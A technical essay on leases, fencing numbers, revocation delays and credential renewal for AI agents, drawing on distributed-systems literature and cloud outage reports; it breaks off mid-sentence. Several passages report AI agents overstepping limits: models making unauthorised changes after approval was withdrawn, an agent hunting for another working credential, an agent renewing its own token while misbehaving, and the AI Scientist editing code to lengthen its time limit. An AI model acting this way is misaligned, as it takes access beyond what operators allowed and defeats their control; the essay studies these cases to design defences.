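### A write from the previous holder

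Suppose agents A and B both edit one configuration file and use a lock to take turns. The lock service numbers each grant of the lock, and the agents include their grant's number in every request to the storage service.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | A receives grant 33 with a 60-second lease and reads the file. |
| 14:00:40 | A checks its lease and finds 20 seconds left. |
| 14:00:41 | A's process pauses just before sending its write. |
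| 14:01:00 | A's lease ends. |
| 14:01:05 | B receives grant 34 and reads the file. |
| 14:01:10 | B writes its change, and the storage service records the number 34. |
| 14:02:00 | A resumes and sends its write with the number 33. The storage service refuses it. |

Without the numbers, A's write would have erased B's change, even though the lock service had done everything correctly.

A's check at 14:00:40 was correct too. Checking later would shorten the time between the check and the write, but a process can still pause in between, as Kleppmann (2016) points out in an essay on distributed locks. Some programming languages stop the whole program to reclaim memory, occasionally for minutes. A slow disk read can also pause a process, as can SIGSTOP, a signal that suspends a process until another signal resumes it. An operator who suspends an agent instead of killing it therefore creates this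 risk.

A hard kill prevents the agent from resuming, but its last request may still be in transit. Suppose A had sent its write at 14:00:41, the operator had killed A a second later, and the network had delayed the write for 79 seconds. The write would again have arrived at 14:02:00. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds.

### Fencing numbers and sequencers

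The grant numbers in this example are fencing numbers. The storage service stores the highest number it has received for the file and rejects any request with a lower one. This check needs no clock and works whether A is dead, paused or slow.

Chubby lets a lock holder request a short string called a sequencer. According to Burrows, it contains the lock's name, whether the holder has exclusive or shared use, and a number that rises each time the lock goes from free to held. The client sends the sequencer with its request. A server with its own Chubby session can check it against its cached copy of Chubby's data, while other servers compare it with the most recent sequencer they have seen. Chubby has the lock-delay for servers that can't check sequencers.

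Chubby protects itself from old messages in a similar way. Each new master chooses a new epoch number, which clients must include in every call, and rejects calls with an older number.

Developers can get fencing numbers from several other lock services. Kleppmann suggests using ZooKeeper's transaction or version numbers, and Hazelcast offers a lock that supplies a number with each grant. The etcd project publishes two small programs that reproduce the problem: a client that tries to write after its lease has expired, and a storage server that can refuse the write.

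The numbers should accompany every access under the lock, reads as well as writes, as Kleppmann recommends. Suppose A's write had arrived at 14:01:07, after B had read the file but before B wrote to it. If B's read carried no number, the highest number on record would still be 33, and the storage service would accept A's write. B would then overwrite A's change with a version based on the old file.

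A fencing number also has no effect until somebody else uses the lock. If A dies and no other agent takes the lock, 33 remains the highest number and A's delayed write succeeds. An operator who wants to block a dead agent's delayed writes can take the lock and send one harmless request with the new number.

### The argument over Redlock

Kleppmann's essay criticized Redlock, a locking method built on Redis, a data store that many developers use for locks. A Redlock client requests the same lock from several independent Redis servers, typically five, and holds the lock if a majority grant it quickly enough.

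According to Kleppmann, a single Redis server is good enough for a lock used only for efficiency, where a failure would just make two programs do the same work twice. He considers Redlock unsafe when correctness depends on the lock, such as when a failure would let two programs corrupt a file. His reasons are that Redlock supplies no fencing numbers and fails if clock errors, pauses or network delays exceed certain limits.

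Two examples support this. In one, a client gets the lock from three of the five servers, and then one of those servers' clocks jumps forward and ends its lease early. That server and the remaining two can now give the lock to another client. In the other, a client pauses while the servers' replies are on their way. It resumes after the leases have ended, reads the replies and acts as if it holds the lock.

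Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of Redis, replied the next day (antirez, 2016). A Redlock client reads its clock before it asks for the lock and again after the replies arrive, and it gives up the lock if too much time has passed. This prevents the failure in the delayed-replies example, but the client can still pause after the second reading, and Sanfilippo accepts that it may then use an expired lock. He argues that every lock with automatic expiry has this weakness. That is true, but it means Redlock needs fencing as much as the others do.

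Antirez agreed that Redis should switch to monotonic time and planned to make the change within weeks. The documentation for Valkey, an open-source fork of Redis, still warns that Valkey's expiry mechanism doesn't use a monotonic clock, although the page is marked as needing review. Kleppmann's point about clock jumps therefore still matters to anyone using Redlock with Valkey.

Redlock attaches a long random string to each lock, and antirez argued that this could replace a fencing number. A client would write its string to the resource before starting work, then make its change only if the string was still there. In the example above, B's string would have replaced A's, so the storage service would have refused A's late write.

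This works less well if A pauses before writing its string. When A resumes, its string replaces B's, and the storage service refuses B even though B holds the lock. A delayed message from a dead agent could have the same effect. Random strings can show that another client has interfered, but not which client received the lock later.

The reply is more persuasive about resources that can't check anything. People often use a lock because they have no other control over the resource, for example when a program calls another company's service or moves a physical object. A fencing number is useless if the receiving service ignores it. Some payment services let the caller attach a unique ID so that a repeated request has no further effect, but a late first request still goes through.

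Antirez also asked why anyone would need a strong lock if the storage service can already reject conflicting writes. In that case, a strong lock is often unnecessary. Cursor's second scheme worked without a lock by rejecting writes based on an out-of-date copy. A lock can still improve efficiency by keeping an agent from spending an hour on work that the storage service will reject.

Kleppmann stood by the essay's conclusions after reading the reply, but the two sides have since moved closer on fencing. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a later guide by antirez, recommends fencing numbers for critical applications, and Valkey's documentation recommends them for any distributed lock. If the resource can't check a fencing number, an expiring lock makes a conflict less likely but can't rule it out, so it shouldn't be the only protection where a mistake would cause serious harm.

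### Approvals that are out of date

Cloud tokens avoid part of this problem because the storage service checks the expiry time when a request arrives. If a token expires at 14:40, a write sent at 14:39 that arrives at 14:41 will fail. But this check doesn't catch other changes that happen while an agent works. An agent may read an approval at the start of a task and act on it an hour later, after someone has withdrawn it or changed the file it covered.

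*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories (notices of flaws that vendors have fixed) for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In each case, the product could do something that the user's approval or the operator's policy didn't cover.

In five of the advisories, something changed between the approval and the action. For example, OpenClaw could run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it, or carry out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action. Cursor could show the user a command but hide some of its arguments. Claude Code could install a plugin from a branch with the same name as the exact version the user had approved.

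Shorter approvals would leave less time for the changes in the five cases but wouldn't help with the other 12. The count is also weak evidence of how common each flaw is, since 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw.

### Checking authority at the moment of commit

Santos-Grueiro proposes that a service check an agent's authority at commit, the point when it makes a change permanent. The service must find at least one complete justification for the exact change, which requires that:

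- an approval is still in force and covers this change
- the facts behind the approval, such as the version of a file, are still current
- any steps that had to come first have finished
- the request has the approved target, operation and content
- nobody has cancelled the branch of work that produced it.

These conditions must all hold for the same justification. Suppose approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still in force and version 8 is current, so a service that checked those two facts separately would allow the change, although no approval for version 8 remains.

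The service must also check and write in one indivisible step, such as a single database transaction. Otherwise there is a gap between the check and the write, as there was for agent A, whose process paused after checking its lease. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a program looked up an approval and then sent its write. The program caught approvals the owner had withdrawn before the lookup but missed every one withdrawn just after it.

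A single transaction is harder to arrange when one service holds the approvals and another holds the tickets. In that case, the approval service issues a reservation, a short-lived permission that works once and only for the exact change. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. If the reservation lasts for time τ and each clock is within ε of true time, the ticket service can accept it for at most:

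τ + 2ε

A reservation is itself a lease, so it remains valid until it expires even if the owner withdraws the original approval. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds, it can stay valid for up to 1.01 seconds after the withdrawal, whereas a typical cloud token can stay valid for an hour.

Reservations can be even shorter. In a test on two cloud machines, 96.75% of changes to separate tickets finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, and practically all finished within 300 milliseconds. The program that selected the justification added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

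In practice, the method works only if someone lists every fact that an approval depends on and every change goes through a service that makes the check.

### Whether agents notice the change themselves

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would stop on their own when they lost their authority. Five models each worked through 18 tasks on local services, under instructions that allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

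In some runs the agent received no signal, in some it received a notice, and in others it had a tool for checking the status. The table shows how many runs completed the task with an unauthorised change when the service did not check authority at commit. Each figure is out of 36 runs unless otherwise stated.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
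| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The totals for Fable are lower because Anthropic's programming interface refused some of the requests.

The notice worked very well for the three strongest models. Qwen failed 15 times in that column, 12 of them because it sent the write together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, Sonnet in 12, and Qwen in none.

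Without a signal, the agents couldn't always have discovered the change, but in 14 of the 36 runs they could have found it with their ordinary tools. GPT still made an unauthorised change in 8 of those 14, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13. The tasks were artificial and each ran once per condition, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary work.

In other cases the model could not react. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, can hold a write until a person approves it, but it then carries out the write without checking whether anything changed during the wait. When Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts during the wait, LangChain still made all 28 writes. With a check added before the tool ran, it made none.

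An agent can continue its task after a request is refused. In a set of coding tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish code after the owner had withdrawn permission for the production site without notice. The service refused all 12 attempts. After 11 of the refusals, the agent followed its instructions and published to a test site for which it had separate permission.

None of this helps with a dead agent's last request. The agent can't read a notice or cancel a write it has already sent, so the service that receives the write has to refuse it.

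### Delays across tool gateways

A gateway between the agent and that service may have out-of-date information. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, four gateways went on admitting calls after a receiver had stored the revocation but failed to pass it on. To show where a revocation can stall, they divide its progress into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender puts it in a queue.
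3. The receiver acknowledges it.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway enforces it.
6. No forbidden call takes effect during a set period afterwards.

The first four stages can look exactly the same whether or not the gateways ever receive the revocation.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of deciding that a revocation was complete on eight test cases, only one of which was a real success. Counting a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it gave the wrong answer in seven cases. Waiting for every gateway to confirm gave the wrong answer in five, because some calls had already taken effect or nobody had yet established that they hadn't. Checking all six stages gave the right answer every time, but the test reused cases designed for that method.

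A revocation can arrive late even when nothing has failed. In another test, one receiver was sent revocations, while the other had to poll for them. Until the second receiver polled, its gateway allowed calls that the other gateway was already blocking. If a receiver polls once a minute, a dead agent's leftover script could keep making calls through its gateway for up to an extra minute. Polling is also not a reliable backup for a failed delivery, because the sender stops listing a message as waiting once a receiver has acknowledged it.

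The framework that runs the agent can also make it look as if everything has stopped when it hasn't. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that a tool's effects can occur after a run has officially been cancelled or timed out.

### Work that a service has already accepted

Some requests arrive in time, with valid authority, but have their main effect later. Suppose that shortly before it died at 14:00, the agent in the running example put a message in a queue, scheduled a job for 02:00 and paid a supplier. Its last credential expires at midnight.

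A remote worker can still act on the queued message because it uses its own credentials, as in Zhu and Wang's example. A sub-agent with separate credentials can likewise still act on work the agent handed to it.

If the scheduler uses its own identity, the scheduled job will run at 02:00, two hours after the agent's last credential expires. Someone has to find and delete the job before then.

These delayed actions are easier to control if the worker that performs them checks again just before acting. A message could include the approval's ID and a deadline, and the worker could check both. OpenClaw's fix for its queued actions checks the policy too early, when it delivers the action to another machine, and the policy may change before that machine acts.

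A completed payment is different because there is nothing left to check. In some card payments, the seller first places a hold on the money and collects it later. An uncollected hold lapses by itself, much like a lease. Once the seller has collected the money, returning it requires a refund request from a person or program with valid authority.

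## What renewal costs and how long a lease should last

The shorter a lease or token lasts, the sooner a dead agent loses its rights. But terms of only a few seconds require frequent renewals, which use up the issuer's capacity, and a healthy agent that can't renew in time loses its rights just as a dead one does.

### The load on the issuer

Gray and Cheriton worked out the first cost for their file server. Suppose *N* workstations each read a file *R* times a second and write to it *W* times a second, and *S* of them have a copy whenever somebody writes. The number of messages the server handles each second to keep the copies correct is then:

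load = 2*NR*/(1 + *R* t_c) + *NSW*

The first part is the messages for lease requests. Each one takes two messages, a request and a reply, and the lease covers the read that prompted it plus about *R* t_c more reads before the usable term t_c runs out. The second part is the messages for approvals. The workstations together make *NW* writes a second, and each write takes *S* messages, one from the server to all the leaseholders and a reply from each leaseholder except the writer. This part is zero if nobody shares the file or there are no leases.

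Only the first part depends on the term, and it falls steeply at first and then levels off. Gray and Cheriton recorded the file traffic while a workstation recompiled a large program, and counted 0.864 reads a second. Without leases, 30% of the server's traffic went on checking copies. They reported the 10-second figures below, and the other rows follow from their formula:

| Term | Checking traffic, compared with no lease | Total traffic above that of an endless lease |
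|---|---|---|
| No lease | 100% | 43% |
| 1 second | 54% | 23% |
| 10 seconds | 10% | 4.5% |
| 30 seconds | 4% | 1.6% |
| 60 seconds | 2% | 0.8% |

A 10-second lease cut the server's total traffic by 27%. Extending the lease to 60 seconds would save less than 4% more, and other users would then wait up to a minute, instead of 10 seconds, for a crashed workstation's lease to expire. A somewhat longer term is worthwhile when the server is distant. Gray and Cheriton calculated that with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, a 10-second term made responses 10.1% slower than an endless lease, and a 30-second term made them 3.6% slower.

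If *SW* is larger than 2*R*, leases of any length make things worse, because the approvals add more overhead than the leases save. This could easily happen with a status file that dozens of agents keep rewriting.

The formula assumes that a workstation renews only when it next needs the file, so an idle one sends nothing. An agent holding a lock can't wait that long, because the lock would lapse while the agent was busy elsewhere. It has to renew before the lock expires, whether or not it is using the lock, so the load depends only on the number of holders and how often each one renews.

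For system files that everybody reads and hardly anybody changes, Gray and Cheriton suggested that the server broadcast a lease extension to all workstations at regular intervals. Workstations don't have to request renewals, and a dead one does little harm, because the server leaves a file out of the next broadcast when somebody wants to change it. This would be a bad way to renew locks, because the server would keep renewing a dead agent's lock too.

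Burrows found that 93% of the calls to a typical Chubby cell over ten minutes were KeepAlives, which renew a client's session. The cell had 22,000 directly connected clients and handled between 1,000 and 2,000 calls a second. If each client renews every 12 seconds, renewals come to about 1,800 calls a second, which fits that range. Attempts to take a lock made up 31 calls in a million, or about one for every 30,000 renewals.

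An overloaded Chubby master typically fails by answering KeepAlives too late, so live clients lose their sessions. This tends to happen above 90,000 sessions. With 90,000 clients, lengthening the lease term under load from 12 seconds to about 60 cuts renewals from 7,500 a second to 1,500, but dead clients then keep their locks longest when the cell is busiest. Burrows also designed proxies that would each renew on behalf of perhaps 10,000 clients. The master would receive far fewer KeepAlives, but every client would depend on two machines instead of one.

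Newer storage can handle a much higher load. Massri and Różacki (2025), in *How Google Does It*, describe an experimental Kubernetes cluster of 130,000 machines, which needed 13,000 lease updates a second, or one from each machine every ten seconds. It kept the records in a store based on Spanner, Google's distributed database, and they saw no bottleneck there. Few operators have that many agents, so the load on a well-built lock service probably doesn't limit the lease term for most of them.

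### Ten thousand agents

If each agent renews after a third of the term (*h* = *T*/3), the average residual window, *T* − *h*/2, is five-sixths of the term.

| Term | Renewals a second | Average residual window | Shortest issuer outage that can cut off a healthy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 500 | 50 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 33 | 12.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 8 | 50 minutes | 40 minutes |

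The load multiplied by the average window is the same in every row, so halving the window doubles the load.

AWS by default accepts 600 requests a second to its token service from one account in one region. The request rate in the one-minute row would use over 80% of that limit, although AWS role credentials last at least 15 minutes. The rate in the 15-minute row would use less than 6%.

These figures assume one lease per agent. If each agent had 40 separate leases with a one-minute term, the issuer would face 20,000 renewals a second, a good reason to put all of an agent's leases under one session, as Chubby does. Burrows gives an extreme case from Google's use of DNS. In a job of 3,000 programs that each needed every other's address, a 60-second lifetime for addresses would have required 150,000 lookups a second, when a server of the time could handle perhaps 50,000.

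The averages also assume that renewals arrive evenly. If an operator starts all 10,000 agents at the same moment, they will all try to renew at once, and a service that handles 600 requests a second will need 17 seconds to process them. Harnesses can spread out these requests by each renewing early by a small random amount of time.

### When healthy agents can't renew

The last column of that table shows the more serious constraint. If an agent loses contact with its issuer *s* seconds after a renewal, it has *T* − *s* seconds left, the same as if it had died at that moment. Shortening the term so that dead agents lose their rights sooner therefore also shortens the outage that a live agent can survive.

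AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) shows what can happen when many leases lapse together. At 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend, disappeared in the Northern Virginia region. The cause was a late write, much like those in the previous section. A program checked that its address list was newer than the one in use, but it then ran into long delays and overwrote a list that was newer still. A second program then deleted the first program's list as outdated, which removed all the addresses.

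Amazon's machine-rental service, EC2, has a management program that keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. Those checks relied on DynamoDB, and when they began to fail, the leases gradually timed out over the next two and a half hours. Machines customers were already renting kept running. But EC2 doesn't start new machines on a server without a lease, so customers who asked for one got an error about insufficient capacity, even though the servers themselves were fine.

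DynamoDB was back at 02:25, and the management program set about leasing all the servers again. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure put more work in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says that it had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 04:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the program's hosts, which emptied the queues. Every server had a lease again by 05:28. Getting the leases back had taken three hours, longer than the database fault that caused them to lapse. (New machines then had trouble connecting to the network, because a backlog had built up there as well, and EC2 recovered fully only at 13:50.)

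An issuer can get stuck like this when, for example, 10,000 agents lose their leases and all request new ones at once. Suppose the issuer handles 100 requests a second in order of arrival, and an agent that has waited ten seconds abandons its request and sends another.

1. In the first ten seconds, 1,000 agents get leases.
2. The other 9,000 ask again, but their new requests are behind 9,000 old ones that nobody is waiting for any more.
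3. The issuer needs 90 seconds to work through the old requests. Every ten seconds, another 9,000 join the queue.
4. By the time the issuer reaches any request, its sender has given up on it.

The same issuer would have easily handled normal operation, in which 10,000 agents with one-hour leases send it only eight renewals a second. An operator should therefore test how long it takes to grant every lease again from nothing. AWS says it is building such tests for EC2. It also helps if agents wait longer after each failure before retrying, and if the issuer discards requests that have already timed out.

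Expired credentials caused a separate problem in Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service. When a Redshift machine's credentials expire without renewal, an automatic process replaces the machine. This is reasonable if the machine has failed, but during the outage many machines' credentials expired because of the fault elsewhere, and the process tried to replace them when EC2 couldn't supply replacements. The affected databases were stuck partway through the replacement and couldn't answer queries. Amazon's staff restored the last of them at 04:05 on 21 October, almost 26 hours after DynamoDB had recovered. The automation would have done less damage if it had paused and alerted staff once an implausible number of machines seemed to have failed at the same time.

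The token service also had errors and delays for two periods of 88 minutes each. An agent that renewed a one-hour token every 20 minutes would have had 40 to 60 minutes left when each period began. If every renewal request had failed, it would have lost access before the period ended. AWS doesn't describe a total failure, so an agent that kept retrying may well have renewed its token.

But retries can make an outage worse, as happened in Microsoft's cloud a few months later. According to a review by Azure (2026), a faulty policy change on 2 February had blocked work on virtual machines in many regions. When engineers reversed it, the blocked work resumed all at once and overwhelmed the service that issues managed-identity tokens in the East US region. Automatic retries added to the load, and the system redirected some of them to West US, which overwhelmed the service there too. Engineers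 added capacity twice, but this didn't fix the problem. About six hours after the token failures began, they restored the service by removing all traffic and letting it back gradually.

Long-lived tokens give some protection against an outage like that. If agents replaced Azure's 24-hour managed-identity tokens only at expiry, and the expiry times were evenly spread, about a quarter of the tokens would have expired during those six hours, compared with all of them if they had lasted one hour.

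A second issuer can also help. AWS recommends its regional token services over the single global one, partly for redundancy, and an agent that can use two regions can still renew its credentials when one fails. Operators can't always choose how long credentials last, though. AWS's *Host credentials through network disconnections* covers machines on a customer's own premises that belong to a Kubernetes cluster on AWS. If these machines get their credentials through AWS Systems Manager, the lifetime is fixed at one hour, so the credentials will expire during an outage that lasts all afternoon.

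A program can also keep using its old credentials when it can't get new ones in time. smithy-rs' *RFC*, a design document for AWS's Rust tools, allows this even when the old credentials may have expired. Related source code on docs.rs logs a warning that it is extending the expiry because of an availability problem and will try again soon. This keeps the program from discarding credentials that a service might still accept, but the service can still reject them, so it doesn't extend a dead agent's residual window.

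If verifiers accepted expired tokens during an outage, healthy agents could keep working, but so could every leftover script. An attacker who had copied a token would then have a reason to cause an outage. This may be acceptable for tokens that only permit reading public data. For tokens that permit deletions or payments, it would be safer to let the agents stop.

### Tokens that expire in the middle of a task

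A healthy agent's lease or credentials can also expire before it finishes a long task. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI security when authorization outlives intent* points out that agents may run for days or weeks, while most identity systems still assume a session with a clear start and end.

Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* recommends that a credential last as long as the task, which for an agent is often minutes. That works when somebody knows how long the task will take, but with agents often nobody does, and a token that covers the longest plausible task will leave a dead agent with hours of access. Renewal removes the need to estimate the task's length. An agent can do a three-day job on 15-minute tokens by renewing every five minutes, 864 times in all, and if it dies, its last token stays valid for at most 15 minutes (plus any leeway).

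Renewing the harness's token doesn't update every program the agent has already started, because many tools read their token only once, when they start. If the harness gives an export program a token with ten minutes left and then renews its own, the export may still fail after ten minutes. With one-hour tokens renewed every 20 minutes, a new program always gets at least 40 minutes. If the harness replaces tokens only when they expire, a program that needs 15 minutes has a one in four chance of starting too late to finish. The harness can avoid this by checking the token's remaining time before each long step and renewing the token first if there isn't enough.

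Expiry can cause harm if it comes between two steps that both need to be completed. Suppose an agent switches off a website to upgrade its database, and the agent's token expires before it can switch the site back on. The site stays off until the agent gets a new token or a person steps in. A hard kill at that moment would have the same result, so an operator who has made a task safe to kill at any point has largely dealt with expiry as well. Operators usually do this by putting the steps in a single transaction where possible, and otherwise by making each step safe to repeat.

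The harness should handle an expired token itself. When a service rejects a request because the token has expired, it hasn't carried out the request, so the harness can fetch a new token and send the request again. If the harness passes the error to the model instead, the model may try to get around it by looking for another credential that works. Resending is less safe when a request gets no reply, because the service may already have acted on it.

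### Counting actions instead of minutes

The residual window measures time, but the damage depends on what happens in that time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that time limits suit people much better than agents, because agents act so much faster. If a program makes *v* requests a second with a credential that lasts *T* seconds, then the number of requests it can make after somebody revokes the credential is at most:

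actions = *v* × *T*

A 60-second credential allows 60 requests at one request a second, which is roughly a person's pace. It allows 6,000 at 100 requests a second and 600,000 at 10,000 a second.

The same calculation applies to processes that continue after the agent dies, with the residual window in place of *T*. In the running example, the cloud token has 40 minutes left when the operator kills the agent. In that time, a leftover script can use the token 2,400 times at one request a second, or 240,000 times at 100 requests a second.

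Parakhin's alternative is a credential that is good for *n* uses. After the last use, the agent must ask the issuer for another, and the issuer refuses if anyone has revoked the agent's rights. An agent that used the credential *k* times before the revocation can use it only *n* − *k* more times, however fast it works.

Parakhin compared this with three other methods in a simulation of an agent that updates sales records 100 times per "tick", the simulator's unit of time. The issuer revoked the agent's rights at the start.

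| Method | Limit on actions after revocation | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer notifies the agent, with a delay of 5 ticks | Speed × delay | 500 |
| The agent checks with the issuer about every 23 ticks | Speed × (delay + checking interval) | 2,400 |
| The credential expires after 60 ticks | Speed × term | 6,000 |
| The credential is good for 50 uses | 50 | 50 |

All ten runs gave identical results because the scenario has no randomness. The simulation confirms that the program follows the formulas, and a reader could get the same numbers by multiplication. The 120-fold gap between the last two rows also depends on the numbers Parakhin picked. A credential that expired after half a tick would have allowed 50 actions too.

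Such a short term would be impractical, and the use limit might be too. An agent that makes 100 requests a second and has 50 uses per credential must renew twice a second. Ten thousand of these agents would send 20,000 renewals a second, 40 times as many as with one-minute leases. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% of operations for *n* = 50 and 10% for *n* = 10, but even a small percentage can put a heavy load on the issuer when agents are this fast. For a given speed, reducing exposure takes more renewals with either kind of limit. The advantage of a use limit is that the renewal rate adjusts to each agent's speed, so the operator doesn't have to predict which agents will be fast.

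The other two scenarios give weaker support for use limits than the first. In one, ten agents in a bank each acted in about half of the ticks. The 60-use credential let through 32.3 actions on average and the expiring one 29.9, so the use limit had no advantage at low speed. In the other, an agent started to misbehave and the issuer revoked its rights automatically. Parakhin reports 16.0 actions with a use limit against 2,950.8 with a lease, a 184-fold difference. But the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so the lease could not expire during the run. The ratio would have been larger in a longer run and much smaller with a sensible lease term.

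These simulations were small, with at most ten agents, and Parakhin acknowledges several other limitations. A limit of *n* uses counts actions regardless of what they do, so an attacker could pick the *n* most harmful ones, and a single request can delete a database. It would make sense to set separate budgets, say 500 reads and one deletion, but the operator would have to know which requests are dangerous. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so an agent with ten credentials of 50 uses each can take 500 actions. Revoking a credential also doesn't remove what the agent has already read.

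In Parakhin's simulation, the agent counts down its own remaining uses and asks for a new credential at zero, but nothing would make a leftover script with a copy of the credential do the same. The services that receive the requests would have to count instead. Several services would need a shared record, which brings back the call to a central system that self-contained tokens avoid. An issuer could avoid this by dividing the budget, for example by giving each of five services ten of the 50 uses, but the agent would then run out at one service while it still had uses left at the others.

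A credential limited only by uses doesn't lapse with time. If an operator kills an agent with 30 uses left, whoever finds the credential next year can still use it 30 times. A credential that ends after *n* uses or *T* seconds, whichever comes first, allows at most the smaller of *n* and *v* × *T* actions. Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten requests a second shouldn't have time-limited credentials, but that goes too far if it means dropping the time limit.

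### Choosing a term

An operator can derive three limits on the lease term from these considerations. Suppose again that there are 10,000 agents and that the issuer accepts 600 requests a second. The operator wants healthy agents to survive a 15-minute outage, and wants no more than 1,000 requests to get through from a leftover script that makes one request a second.

If the agents renew after a third of the term, the limits are:

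- For the issuer to keep up, the term must be at least 50 seconds.
- To survive the outage, two-thirds of the term must be at least 15 minutes, so the term must be at least 22.5 minutes.
- To limit the script, the term must be at most 1,000 seconds, or about 16.7 minutes.

No term meets the last two requirements unless the agents renew more often. If they renew after a tenth of the term, at least nine-tenths of it is left when an outage begins, so a term of 1,000 seconds leaves at least 15 minutes. The issuer then handles 100 renewals a second, well within its limit. The average residual window rises from 833 seconds to 950, but the worst case stays at 1,000.

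More frequent renewal can't help beyond that point. For live agents to keep their rights through a 30-minute outage, dead agents must keep theirs for at least 30 minutes too. Operators usually deal with this by giving different rights leases of different lengths. An agent could have an hour-long token for reading files and a five-minute one for deleting them. In a 30-minute outage it could keep reading, provided it had renewed the longer token regularly, but once the shorter token expired it couldn't delete anything until the outage ended.

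## Who may renew

A short term limits how long a dead agent's credential can be used only if nothing renews it after the agent dies. It does not limit an agent that is still running and renewing. Suppose an agent can renew its own 15-minute token, and at 14:00 it starts deleting files it was supposed to keep. If it renews the token every five minutes, the token will still work at midnight, and the lease scheme will have worked as designed. Regular renewals show only that something is still running, so a lease can detect that an agent has died but not that it is misbehaving.

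A periodic token in Vault has a fixed period, such as five minutes or two hours, that restarts with each renewal. HashiCorp's *Tokens* explains that a system may keep such a token for as long as it is running and renewing it, and that the token expires fairly soon after the system shuts down. This design suits a service that needs its database connections for months, but an agent that ignores its instructions can also keep renewing its token while it runs.

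### Three places for the renewer

The renewals can come from the agent's own harness, a helper (a small program on the same machine), or a supervisor (a program on another machine that the agent can't control).

| Event | The harness renews | A helper renews | A supervisor renews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is killed | Renewals stop at once | Renewals continue until the helper notices | Renewals continue until the supervisor notices |
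| The agent hangs | Renewals may continue in the background | Renewals continue unless the helper checks for progress | Renewals continue unless the supervisor checks for progress |
| The agent misbehaves | The agent keeps renewing | The agent may be able to take over the helper | The supervisor can refuse, if it finds out |
| The renewer dies first | The agent dies with it | A healthy agent loses its rights within one term | Many healthy agents may lose their rights within one term |

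Self-renewal works best after a hard kill, because the agent is also the renewer and killing it stops renewal. It is weaker when another program has a copy of the token. Vault lets a token renew itself by default, so a leftover script with a copy can keep renewing it after the agent is dead. The residual window then no longer depends on the term, and ends only when the token reaches a limit on its total lifetime or an operator revokes it.

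A helper can run under a separate user account and give the agent only the current token, which keeps the means of renewal away from the agent. But the helper keeps running when the agent dies. The simplest way for it to detect the death is to start the agent as its own child process, since the operating system notifies a parent when a child exits. A helper that only looks up a process number may get this wrong, because the system reuses those numbers and the process may be a wrapper around the real one. If the machine loses power, the helper stops too. If the agent has administrator rights on the machine, the separate account offers little protection.

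When Vault creates a token, it also returns an accessor, a reference that another program can use to look up the token's properties, renew it or revoke it. The accessor doesn't reveal the token, so a supervisor with its own permission to renew an agent's token can keep it alive without being able to act as the agent. HashiCorp gives the example of Nomad, a job scheduler, which can store each job's accessor and revoke the job's token when the job ends. The operator must also remove the agent's permission to renew its own token, or the agent could keep the token alive after the supervisor refuses to renew it.

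Even if the agent can't tamper with the renewer, the renewer still needs to check on the agent. AWS, for example, automatically renews the credentials on its rented machines whether or not the agent there is behaving well or even running.

If the renewer takes up to *D* seconds to notice a death, and the term is *T*, then:

longest residual window = *D* + *T*

In the running example, suppose the agent's 60-second lock lease comes up for renewal every 20 seconds. Suppose also that the supervisor in this table last received a heartbeat at 13:59:55, five seconds before the kill, and gives up after 45 seconds without another:

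| Who renews | Last renewal | Lease ends |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | 13:59:50 | 14:00:50 |
| A helper that learns of the exit at once | 13:59:50 | 14:00:50 |
| The supervisor | 14:00:30 | 14:01:30 |
| A helper that never checks | Just before the helper stops | Up to a minute after the helper stops |

A supervisor can avoid the extra 40 seconds by renewing the lease only when the agent sends a request. A dead agent sends none, and the supervisor can refuse a misbehaving one, so the lease ends within one term in either case. A leftover script might send requests in the agent's place, so the supervisor can require proof that the sender holds a key that exists only in the harness's memory and is lost in a hard kill.

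The supervisor can then fail too. Suppose an operator runs two supervisors, each independently down 1% of the time. Agents are without a renewer 0.01% of the time if either supervisor can renew, and 1.99% of the time if both have to agree. But if either can renew, a single faulty or compromised supervisor can keep a misbehaving agent going.

### What agents have done with limits and credentials in reach

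In 2024, Sakana AI described the AI Scientist, a system that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to change the code to lengthen the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It was much weaker than today's agents, and it didn't need a hidden purpose to do this. A longer limit was one way to finish the task, and the system could edit the code that set the limit. The same problem can arise when an agent renews its own lease.

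More recent tests looked at credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. Anthropic then counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

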